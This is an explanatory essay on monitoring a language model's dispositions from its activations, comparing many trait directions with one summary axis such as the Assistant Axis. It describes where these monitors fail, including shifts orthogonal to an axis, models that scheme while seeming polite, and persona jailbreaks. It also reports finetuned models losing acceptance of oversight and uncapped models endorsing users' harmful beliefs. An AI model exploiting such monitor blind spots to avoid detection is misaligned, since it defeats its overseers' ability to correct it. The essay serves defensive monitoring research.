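# Many Trait Directions or One Summary Axis for Monitoring a Language Model's Dispositions

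## Reading a disposition from a model's activations

A disposition is a language model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, for example to tell the truth, flatter the user, or stay in the role of a helpful assistant. Developers mostly measure dispositions by asking the model questions and scoring its answers. They can also estimate them from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. A monitor that uses activations can track many named traits separately or produce one reading meant to summarise them all. Both designs use the same few operations on lists of numbers, and those operations explain much of what goes wrong with either.

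Reading a model's activations can reveal a problem that testing its answers misses. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and finetuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) on medical advice, a chosen share of which was subtly harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful and the model reasoned before answering, its replies to questions about self-interest were about as good as those of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often than that copy did. The readings from its activations had moved steadily with the harmful share. Kaplan took those readings with reasoning off, so they would be expected to match the worse behaviour. Still, an evaluator who tested only the model's answers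 with reasoning on would have passed it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives another reason why Anthropic, an AI company, is interested in such monitors. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for an outside reader to catch.

### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, so that an activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Most work in this area assumes that a concept such as honesty corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction.

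Suppose, in three dimensions, that an activation is (2, 1, 2) and the honesty direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The dot product multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, giving 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.0. This is the projection of the activation onto the direction, and it serves as the honesty reading. Because the direction's third entry is 0, an activation of (2, 1, 50) would give the same reading, however different the model's state might be in other respects.

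Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by both lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles, or "orthogonal") to −1 (opposite directions). For example, if the direction for candour is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the direction for formality is (0, 0, 1), candour has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with honesty, while formality has 0. When the activation moves one unit along the honesty direction, the honesty reading rises by 1, the candour reading rises by 0.96 because candour and honesty point in nearly the same direction, and the formality reading doesn't change.

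### Extracting a trait direction

The usual way to find a trait direction is to take a difference of means. In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated this older method, so that the user supplies only a trait's name and description, and called the resulting directions persona vectors. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) explains the method plainly. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn repeated it on a small Llama model in *Neural Transparency* (2025) and documented each step, so their numbers make a convenient example.

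For empathy, a separate language model wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts, which are instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. One pair contrasted deep understanding and compassion with detachment and attention to facts only. This helper model also wrote 40 questions whose answers could show empathy or a lack of it, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. The target model answered every question under each of the ten prompts, producing 400 responses. Because both sets of prompts are used with the same questions, the effect of subject matter should largely cancel when one set's activations are subtracted from the other's.

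Models do not always follow their prompts, so a third model, the judge, scored each response for empathy from 0 to 100. Karny and colleagues kept responses to the empathetic prompts that scored above 50 and responses to the cold prompts that scored below 50. Wu and Henriksson (2026), who built seven trait directions with 20 questions each in *Persona Matters*, also discarded responses that the judge rated incoherent.

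What remains is averaging. For each response the researchers average the activations over all its tokens, then average over the responses on each side, and subtract:

trait vector = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

If the activations average (4, 5, 2) for honest responses and (1, 1, 2) for dishonest ones, the difference is (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the honesty direction used above. The third coordinate is 0 because it is the same in both averages.

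The method varies between teams. Every layer yields its own vector, so researchers have to choose which to use. Karny and colleagues chose the layer whose readings best tracked the trait strength they had asked for, while Wu and Henriksson used a fixed layer near the middle of each model. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, read the activation at the last token of the input, before the model begins its answer. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract a direction for "evil" from the open model gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write any evil responses, which left no activations to average for the evil side of the comparison.

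### Steering as a test of cause and effect

A difference of means shows that two piles of responses differ along some direction. It does not show that the model uses that direction to produce the behaviour. Steering tests this. While the model generates text, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to its activations:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

With α = 2, the activation (2, 1, 2) becomes (3.2, 2.6, 2), and its honesty reading rises from 2.0 to 4.0. If the model's answers become more honest when α is positive and less honest when α is negative, the direction has a causal effect on honesty. Anthropic reported the expected effects for its first three traits. The model talked about unethical acts when steered with the "evil" vector, flattered with the sycophancy vector, and made up facts with the hallucination vector.

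A failed steering test is harder to interpret than a successful one. Zeng and colleagues steered two open models with vectors for up to 53 traits and had a judge score the answers. All nine task-related traits, such as being collaborative or goal-oriented, scored high before steering and barely changed under it. The models may have had little room to show more of those traits, so the directions may not be at fault.

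Successful steering also needs a control, because a strong enough push in any direction will disturb a model. In the smallest model that Wu and Henriksson tested, steering towards the opposite of each of their seven traits lowered the quality of its answers, even when the opposite was "factual" or "serious". To control for such disturbance, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, injected random directions at the same layers and strengths, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. They steered four models with directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people and from general personality profiles. The models' answers to personality and risk questionnaires shifted in 31 of 40 comparisons, but their choices in two gambling-like tasks shifted in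 none of 40. Claims that a direction has a causal effect should therefore specify what it affects.

A reading can also track behaviour without causing it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500 and monitored them with truth probes. A probe is any simple function, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. The models affirmed many falsehoods of the period, and the probes shifted towards "true" on them. But removing the truth directions from the activations weakened the persona's effect on the answers by at most 13%. A monitor does not strictly need a causal direction, but a correlation with no mechanism behind it may not survive further training.

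### States, dispositions and drift

A disposition spans many situations, so an activation at a single token may not reveal it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the readings follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text. The readings alone don't track how any one character feels, including the assistant. For example, a high reading for "desperate" may mean only that the user has just described an eviction notice.

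Personality psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with people. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) describes one influential theory that treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable level, so that behaviour is the stable level, plus a response to the situation, plus noise. Most of the variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within a person, from one moment to the next. The obvious remedy is to average over many situations, as internal monitors roughly do. Nghiem and colleagues run 115 prompts that don't mention the traits under study, on technical, emotional, casual and other topics, and project the mean activation. The average still depends on the choice of prompts and can miss a disposition that appears only in a setting they leave out.

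Drift is a change in this mean activation, and it comes in two forms with different causes. During a conversation the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same while the text in front of it grows. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found such drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations and much less of it in coding. Between training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved as training goes on, the weights change while the test prompts stay the same. For this case Nghiem and colleagues define drift along a trait direction as

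change in reading = (mean activation at the checkpoint · direction) − (mean activation at the start · direction)

where the dot stands for the dot product and the direction comes from the model as it was before finetuning. The practical difference is large. A new conversation gives the model a clean start, but a change in the weights goes with it into every conversation.

### From a trait profile to a summary axis

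A trait profile is the list of projections of one activation, or of one change in activation, onto a set of trait directions. Nghiem and colleagues use seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applies an eight-trait profile to models finetuned on false answers and finds that the drift is largest along dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. The trait labels are useful here because they connect the internal change to a particular kind of bad behaviour.

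A summary axis is one direction meant to capture a broad disposition. Researchers can build it directly by a difference of means, as Lu and colleagues did for closeness to the default assistant character, or from a profile, by weighting each trait's score and adding the results. For example, the weights might be 2/3 for harmlessness, 2/3 for helpfulness and −1/3 for power-seeking, so that a low total is a bad sign. Three invented training runs would then score as follows.

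| Run | Change in harmlessness | Change in helpfulness | Change in power-seeking | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 0 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| C | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Run A has become less harmless and run B only less helpful, yet they get the same score. Run C has become less harmless and more helpful by equal amounts, and its score has not changed. Any score that measures movement along a single direction has this limitation. A weighted total is such a score because adding up weighted projections gives the same result, apart from scale, as projecting once onto the weighted sum of the directions. Changes perpendicular to that sum do not affect the score.

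Principal component analysis can compute the weights, so they don't have to be chosen by hand. It takes a set of vectors, such as the drift of many training runs, and finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component, or PC1. It then removes that direction and finds the one along which the vectors vary most in what remains. The sizes of the weights in the table are invented, but their signs match those that Nghiem and colleagues obtained for these three traits in their PC1.

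Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead describe each activation with more numbers. An SAE is an extra network trained without trait labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. People label the features afterwards by looking at the text on which each one is active. For example, *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) links one feature to agreeableness because it responds to expressions of empathy and compassion.

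The argument for combining traits into fewer axes is mostly convenience, and it is a fair one. When Anthropic's researchers catalogued the values that Claude expresses in conversation, they found more than 3,000, too many to reason about, and Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) reduces them to four axes. That work measured what Claude wrote, not its activations. But an average can hide important changes. In a preliminary run with seven dimensions of behaviour, Kaplan saw clear shifts in self-interest and in acceptance of human oversight while the overall score did not change. *Social Priors* (2026) also notes that drift along the assistant axis shows that a model has moved away from its default character, but not which character has replaced it.

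Keeping all the numbers also creates problems. The honesty and candour readings above rose together after a single movement, so a reader who treated them as two pieces of evidence would be counting the same change twice. A direction may also be mislabelled. And a monitor with 240 trait directions that flags every reading outside its usual 95% range will raise about twelve flags when nothing has changed. The choice between the two monitors therefore depends on what information the single number leaves out and what false conclusions readers might draw from the many numbers.

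## The Assistant Axis as a single summary measure

The Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is the best case for monitoring a single number. It measures how close a model is to its default character, the helpful assistant. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate every kind of character that appears in text. Later stages train it to play one of them when it talks to users. Lu and colleagues asked whether a model can slip out of that character, and whether one direction is enough to detect it.

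### Building the axis

The researchers started from characters rather than traits. With a language model's help, they listed 275 roles, some ordinary (editor, teacher, consultant) and some strange (ghost, oracle, hive). Each role had five system prompts and the same 240 questions, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. Different characters would answer these questions differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The researchers used three open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

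A judge model then sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI but shows some of the role's attributes) and no role-play. Lu and colleagues discarded the responses with no role-play and, for each role, averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play. One role could therefore yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", or none if the model produced too few usable responses. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

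To locate the assistant, they put the same 240 questions to each model with no system prompt, or with a bland one such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is the difference between the two averages:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors)

The Assistant Axis is a difference of means, like a trait direction. Its far end is not an opposite trait, as dishonesty is for honesty, but the average of a couple of hundred characters, including a pirate, a teacher and a ghost. That average is no particular character, so a low reading cannot identify which character has replaced the assistant.

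### Why a contrast and not the first principal component

Lu and colleagues arrived at this formula through principal component analysis of the role vectors. The first component (PC1) had fantastical characters (bard, ghost, leviathan) at one end and sober professional ones (evaluator, reviewer, consultant) at the other. When they projected the default assistant onto PC1, on a scale where the two most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, it was only 0.03 from the nearer end. On each of the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. The method doesn't force this result, since the assistant could easily have been near the middle of the direction along which characters differ most.

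PC1 and the contrast have a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, and above 0.60 at every layer. This is strong agreement, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal. But the two directions still differ noticeably, since a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees.

Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast because PC1 has no guaranteed meaning. PC1 is the direction along which the chosen roles vary most, so it depends on which roles are chosen. For instance, *The Granularity Axis* (2026) applies the same analysis to 75 social roles to test for a leading direction that runs from small-scale roles to large-scale ones. PC1 can also fail with the original list of roles. In Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to one of the three main models, the default assistant did not fall at either end of PC1, and steering along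 PC1 gave ambiguous results. The contrast avoids this problem because its definition includes the assistant, which therefore always scores higher on it than the average role.

### Evidence that the axis is more than an artefact

If one number is to serve as a general measure, different models should organise their characters in a similar way. To check this, Lu and colleagues computed how strongly each role aligned with PC1 in each model and correlated the resulting lists. Every pair of models correlated above 0.92, even though they come from three companies. The models agree less on later components. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 runs from collective beings such as a swarm or a hive to individuals such as a teenager, and the two correlate at 0.89. Gemma's PC2 correlates below 0.61 with either and looks more like a contrast between informal and systematic roles. On PC3, Qwen and Llama correlate at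 only 0.56, and Gemma's component is nearly orthogonal to both.

Lu and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 240 traits in place of the roles. PC1 again had assistant-like qualities at one end (conscientious, methodical, calm) and qualities that developers discourage at the other (flippant, mercurial, bitter), and it correlated above 0.81 between models. This supports the idea that closeness to the assistant is a major way in which characters differ, however they are sampled. But the trait results support stopping at one component less strongly than the role results do, because the second and third components were also fairly consistent across models, with no correlation below 0.70.

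Steering gave causal evidence. When steered away from the assistant, the models took on assigned roles more completely. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a large language model. Under steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, while Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones equally often. Under very strong steering, the models often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The axis therefore controls how readily a model leaves the assistant character, but the identity it adopts instead depends on the model and the prompt.

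The direction seems to exist before assistant training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from models already trained as assistants and used it to steer base models, which have learned only to predict text. When given phrases such as "My job is to" to complete, the steered base models more often described supportive and professional work, such as that of a therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. Much of the assistant character probably comes from the helpful people in the training text.

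### Reading the axis during a conversation

To use the axis as a monitor, Lu and colleagues had three other language models play human users. Each one held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each target model in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. After every turn, they projected the average activation of the response onto the axis.

All three target models drifted in therapy and philosophy conversations, with all three simulated users, but mostly stayed in the assistant's range in writing and coding. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted further in philosophy than in therapy.

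A model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on what the user has just written. The data mostly do not fit the gradual, turn-by-turn slide that the word "drift" suggests. Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning, and used these to predict the model's position in its next response. The latest message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in that position, but only about 10% of the variance in how much the position had changed since the previous turn. Technical questions, how-to requests and editing keep the model near the assistant end of the axis. Emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its inner experience and requests for a distinctive authorial voice move it away. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, since people's messages depend on what came before.

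A model's reading on the Assistant Axis can also recover during a conversation. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading, and the reading fell immediately. Later the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the reading rose back into the assistant's range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, after complying with every earlier unethical request.

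This result is mixed for monitoring dispositions. The reading on the Assistant Axis clearly tracks something relevant to behaviour, but a single low value may reflect the topic more than any lasting tendency. A simple classifier could also recover much of the same signal from the user's messages, without using the model's activations.

### Activation capping

The axis can also serve as a control. Steering all the time risks damaging a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues devised activation capping, which intervenes only when the reading is too low. They set a threshold, τ, and apply this rule at each token:

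new activation = activation − direction × min(projection − τ, 0)

Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (2, 1, 2), which gives a projection of 2.0. With τ = 3, the projection is 1 too low, so the rule adds one unit of the direction. The activation becomes (2.6, 1.8, 2), and its projection is now 3.0. With τ = 1.5, the projection is already high enough, so nothing changes. Although the rule is called a cap, it sets a minimum projection, and it leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to the axis unchanged, including the third number here.

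Lu and colleagues tried capping at several thresholds and over several ranges of layers. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of projections across 912,000 responses, most of them role-play. This is close to the average projection for default-assistant responses. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of each network.

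Their test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that tell a model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without capping, these drew harmful responses from the three models between 65% and 89% of the time, against 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question asked plainly. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic's own summary of the work gives the reduction as roughly 50%.)

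That is a large effect for a change along one direction per layer, but the reduction is relative. If 65% to 89% of jailbreaks succeed at the start, a 60% cut still leaves about 26% to 35% succeeding. Lu and colleagues also chose the setting using the same tests on which they report it, which tends to make the result look better. They also replayed several long conversations with the user's messages unchanged. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up and mentioned that family members were worried. The uncapped model encouraged the belief, while the capped model hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, the uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

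In the body of their paper, Lu and colleagues call the contrast and PC1 equally effective for interventions. But they report in the appendix that capping along PC1 prevented fewer harmful responses than capping along the contrast in both Qwen and Llama.

Capping removes drift along the axis, so it can test whether the drift causes a given behaviour. *Social Priors* tested four finetuned versions of Qwen 3 32B, each trained on a different picture of AI users. All four had moved away from the assistant on the axis that Lu and colleagues released, but capping this drift had no effect on how far the models endorsed the picture they were trained on. A monitor using the axis would have correctly detected that finetuning had changed the models, but correcting the drift would have left the acquired belief in place.

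### Distance from the assistant and harm

Developers care about the axis mainly because drift along it might lead to harm, and Lu and colleagues tested this link. They combined the 275 roles with 10 innocuous questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and recorded the axis reading after each. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as one about strategies for a ransomware attack, and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer.

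The reading after the opening turn correlated with the later rate of harmful answers, with a magnitude between 0.39 and 0.52. Characters further from the assistant gave more harmful answers. Squaring the correlations shows that the reading accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance, so most of the variation in harmful answers is due to other factors. Lu and colleagues give the example of a model playing an angel and a model playing a demon. The two are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often.

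The correlation does not show how asymmetric the relationship is. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while models far from it only sometimes did. In this setting, a high reading is therefore good evidence of safety, and a low reading is a reason to look more closely. A monitor that treated every low reading as dangerous would miss few harmful answers but would flag many harmless personas, such as angels, poets and patient listeners. A trait direction for cruelty or deceit might distinguish these from harmful personas such as demons, though Lu and colleagues did not test that.

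The reassuring half of this result is also limited, because all of these openings changed the model's character with a role prompt. The experiment did not test a model that schemes or flatters while remaining a polite, methodical assistant, and such a model might not score low.

### How much lies off the axis

Lu and colleagues counted how many principal components they needed to account for 70% of the variance among their role vectors, and did the same for traits.

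| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of role variance | Components for 70% of trait variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, calls this space "remarkably low-dimensional". That is true compared with several hundred vectors in thousands of dimensions, but the space still has 4 to 19 dimensions, so a single reading leaves out much of how the roles differ.

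Across 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of persona space accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6% of the total variance in the activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns the content and syntax of the response. If so, a monitor of dispositions should ignore it. But they also suspect that their roles leave out some dimensions of character, and the monitor would miss any such dimension.

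The models' default characters differ too. Lu and colleagues compared each default activation with their trait vectors and found Gemma's assistant closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to strategic, patient and diplomatic. Each of these models is at the assistant end of its own axis, because the axis measures how close a model is to its own default character. A developer who trained a model to be a sycophantic assistant would therefore have to rebuild the axis around that sycophantic default or keep an old axis for comparison.

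### Replications and the problem of other languages

Other researchers have closely reproduced the axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the Qwen axis from only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about as close as two of their own runs were to each other (0.969). They also used the persona-vector method to contrast the assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis, and the resulting direction had a similarity of 0.831 to the published axis. An English axis for this model can evidently be built with little effort.

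Yoo and colleagues' main finding is that the axis varies by language. They translated the prompts and extracted a separate axis in each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, with a mean of 0.743. Noise explains only a little of this variation, since the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Similarity to English was generally higher for languages with more text on the web. Chinese was an exception, at 0.62, even though a Chinese company makes Qwen and the language has a large share of web text. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may include an element of rule-following that the English one lacks, but they could not inspect the training data to check. No native speakers checked the translations, so translation errors may account for some of the variation.

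The threshold fared worse than the direction. Yoo and colleagues projected the model's ordinary, unprompted state in each language onto the English axis and compared it with the English capping threshold. Only English was above it. In the other 30 languages, capping would alter the model's normal behaviour before anyone had tried to change its character, with the largest shifts in the languages with the least web text. A monitor with the same threshold would flag a Swahili-speaking assistant as drifting as early as its first reply. That reading may be partly right, because models are less safe in such languages, but nobody can tell from the projection alone whether it reflects a real difference in character or a badly placed zero point.

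For steering, the choice of axis mattered much less. Yoo and colleagues tested nine languages with harmful requests and a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. Strong steering towards the assistant reduced the share of responses that clearly gave harmful help from 51% to 23%, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. When they steered away from the assistant, the language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English one, a small but statistically significant difference. Steering can work with an imperfectly aligned direction because it still pushes the model the right way, but monitoring with a threshold requires that threshold to be in the right place.

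Readings on the axis need a control because steering with any feature that is not exactly orthogonal to the axis will shift the reading a little, whether or not the feature has anything to do with personas. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast, between the assistant and personas such as Poppy, a talking dog, to measure the effects of steering with individual sparse-autoencoder features. It estimates this background shift from randomly chosen features, then tests whether the feature of interest moves the model by a different amount.

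Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used the same method but replaced the broad cast of characters with eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and a default assistant. In two small Llama models, PC1 cleanly separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones, with the default assistant near the honest group. A similar set of flatterers and critics gave a direction for sycophancy. Mahadik and Skapars then trained probes on only the first three components. These probes usually generalized to new datasets better than probes trained on the full activations, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Discarding most of the activation can evidently make a monitor more reliable, at least when the few directions it keeps come from characters chosen for the behaviour being monitored.

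## When one projection misses a change and when it detects more

Fifty trait readings contain more information than one summary reading, but they do not always detect more changes. If finetuning moves fifty traits slightly in the same direction, an axis that adds them up can show a clear change even when each trait reading looks normal. The same axis will probably miss a large change in one trait if the others stay the same.

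Suppose a developer compares a model's mean activation before and after finetuning and finds that it moved by a vector δ. The developer projects δ onto each trait direction to get the shift in that trait. These shifts are noisy because a different set of prompts would give slightly different means. Dividing each shift by its standard error, the typical size of that noise, puts the shifts on one scale. A result of 3.5 means that the shift is 3.5 times the typical size of the noise.

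The arithmetic is simplest if the trait directions are orthogonal and the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the others. Neither assumption implies the other. For example, readings along orthogonal directions can still rise and fall together if the model's activations tend to vary that way. Trait directions are sometimes nearly orthogonal. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for six internal states, including perceived risk and awareness of being evaluated. Across five models, the absolute cosine similarity between any two probe directions was at most 0.25, and the average was below 0.06. The traits that Nghiem and colleagues monitor overlap more, which changes the numbers below.

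### Three ways an axis can fail

A summary axis u, which has length 1, registers only

u · δ = (length of δ) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the shift and the axis. A shift of 10 standard errors gives a reading of 5 if it lies 60 degrees from the axis, and 0.9 if it lies 85 degrees away. At 90 degrees the expected reading is zero, however large the shift.

In an activation space with 4,096 dimensions, the shifts orthogonal to a given axis form a subspace of 4,095 dimensions. Projecting onto the axis detects none of these shifts, and using more prompts doesn't help, because the expected projection of each shift is exactly zero. Very different changes can therefore get the same score. For example, Nghiem and colleagues found two training runs with almost the same score on their summary axis, although one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

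Two trait shifts can also cancel along the summary axis, as when a model becomes more helpful and less harmless by equal amounts. The combined shift is again orthogonal to the axis, but the separate trait readings show it. They would miss only a shift orthogonal to every trait direction.

Dilution is the third problem. An axis that weights p orthogonal traits equally is

u = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₚ) / √p

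where d₁ to dₚ are the trait directions. Dividing by √p keeps the axis at length 1 and the noise in its reading at one standard error. If one trait shifts by an amount a and the others stay put, the axis registers only a/√p.

Kaplan's preliminary run is a real example, although it measured answers, not activations. The share of aligned answers fell by about 18 percentage points on self-interest and about 16 on acceptance of oversight, though the second fall was only borderline significant. Across all seven dimensions, the change was just −2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. If the dimensions had counted equally and the other five had not changed, the overall fall would have been about 5 points, still within the noise.

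In principle, more prompts can make up for dilution. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so with p traits, the axis needs p times as many prompts to register a one-trait shift as strongly as that trait's own reading does. With 50 traits and the 115 prompts that Nghiem and colleagues use, that means 5,750 prompts. But readings also vary between training runs. Kaplan finetuned models twice on the same data with different random seeds, and some trait readings differed between the two copies by up to about 20% of the full effect of the harmful data. Resampling the prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%. A developer who wants to know what a dataset does to a model, and not just whether one copy has changed, therefore needs standard errors that include the variation between training runs, and extra prompts will barely reduce those errors.

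### Fifty traits and one axis

An axis that weights 50 traits equally gives one reading. Chance pushes that reading beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, so 1.96 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. Monitoring the 50 traits separately requires a stricter threshold, because each reading is another opportunity for a false alarm. Allowing each trait a false alarm rate of 0.1% keeps the overall rate at about 5% and raises the threshold to 3.29.

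Suppose first that finetuning shifts one trait by 3.5 and leaves the other 49 alone. The axis reading shifts by 3.5/√50, or about 0.5, far below its threshold. The trait's reading averages 3.5, above its threshold of 3.29, but noise sometimes pushes it below. At least one trait reading raises an alarm in about 60% of such cases. The axis does so in about 8%, hardly more often than when nothing has changed.

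Now suppose that every trait shifts by 0.6 in the direction that raises the axis reading. The axis reading then averages 50 × 0.6/√50, or about 4.2, and triggers an alarm in 99% of cases. A single trait reading averages 0.6 and exceeds 3.29 less than once in 250 tries, so at least one of the 50 exceeds it in only about 17% of cases. Adding up the readings works here because the total shift grows in proportion to the number of traits, while independent noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of that number.

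The second result depends on the signs of the changes. If 25 traits rise by 0.6 and the other 25 fall by 0.6, the change along the axis is zero, although the model has moved just as far.

### The largest reading and the sum of squares

Reading the 50 traits separately, with an alarm when any of them passes 3.29, amounts to monitoring the largest one, ignoring its sign. Statisticians call this a maximum test. A third option is to square all the readings and add them up:

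T² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₅₀²

where z₁ to z₅₀ are the readings in standard errors. Squaring removes the signs, so opposite shifts no longer cancel.

This sum is the simplest case of Hotelling's T², which Harold Hotelling applied to testing bombsights in 1947. The full formula also corrects for correlations between readings and estimates the noise from data. When nothing has changed and the noise is independent and of known size, the sum averages 50 and exceeds 67.5 about 5% of the time. Factories still use T² widely, and *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes the T² chart as the most common way to monitor several measures of quality at once.

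The table gives the approximate chance that each monitor raises an alarm, with all three set to a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Change, in standard errors | Equal-weight axis | Largest reading | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait by 3.5 | 8% | 60% | 31% |
| One trait up 3.5, another down 3.5 | 5% | 83% | 67% |
| All 50 traits up 0.6 | 99% | 17% | 49% |
| 25 traits up 0.6, 25 down 0.6 | 5% | 17% | 49% |
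| Five traits up 1.8, five down 1.8 | 5% | 53% | 84% |

The sum of squares is never the worst of the three, but it is the best only in the last two rows. Its value depends only on how far the profile has moved. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis, 2009) explains that engineers call such a method directionally invariant, whereas direction-specific methods assume a known direction of change. The axis is direction-specific, and it does extremely well in the third row because someone chose the right direction beforehand.

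Using the sum of squares also loses some of the benefit of trait labels, because an alarm does not identify which trait moved. Bersimis and colleagues call this the most challenging problem in the field. They describe the most valued remedy as splitting T² into a contribution from each variable. If the readings are independent, each trait contributes its own square, so a trait that reads 3.5 adds 12.25 to the total, while a trait that has not moved adds 1 on average. There is more than one way to divide the total when the readings are correlated.

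The largest reading immediately shows which trait may have changed, but it tends to exaggerate the size of the change. When the true shift is 3.5, the readings that pass 3.29 average about 4.2, because the threshold filters out the low ones. Kaplan saw the same effect after choosing self-interest partly for its 18-point fall. When Kaplan measured it again with new questions, the fall was 12 points.

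### Concentrated, spread and unknown patterns

Statisticians call a change sparse if it affects few readings and dense if it affects many. They had long accepted as folklore that sums of squares suit dense changes and maximum tests suit sparse ones. *A Bootstrap Hypothesis Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (2023) proves a version of this for a family of tests that raise each reading to some power and add up the results. A power of 2 gives the sum of squares. As the power grows, the largest reading dominates the total, and the test starts to behave like a maximum test when the power is near the logarithm of the number of readings.

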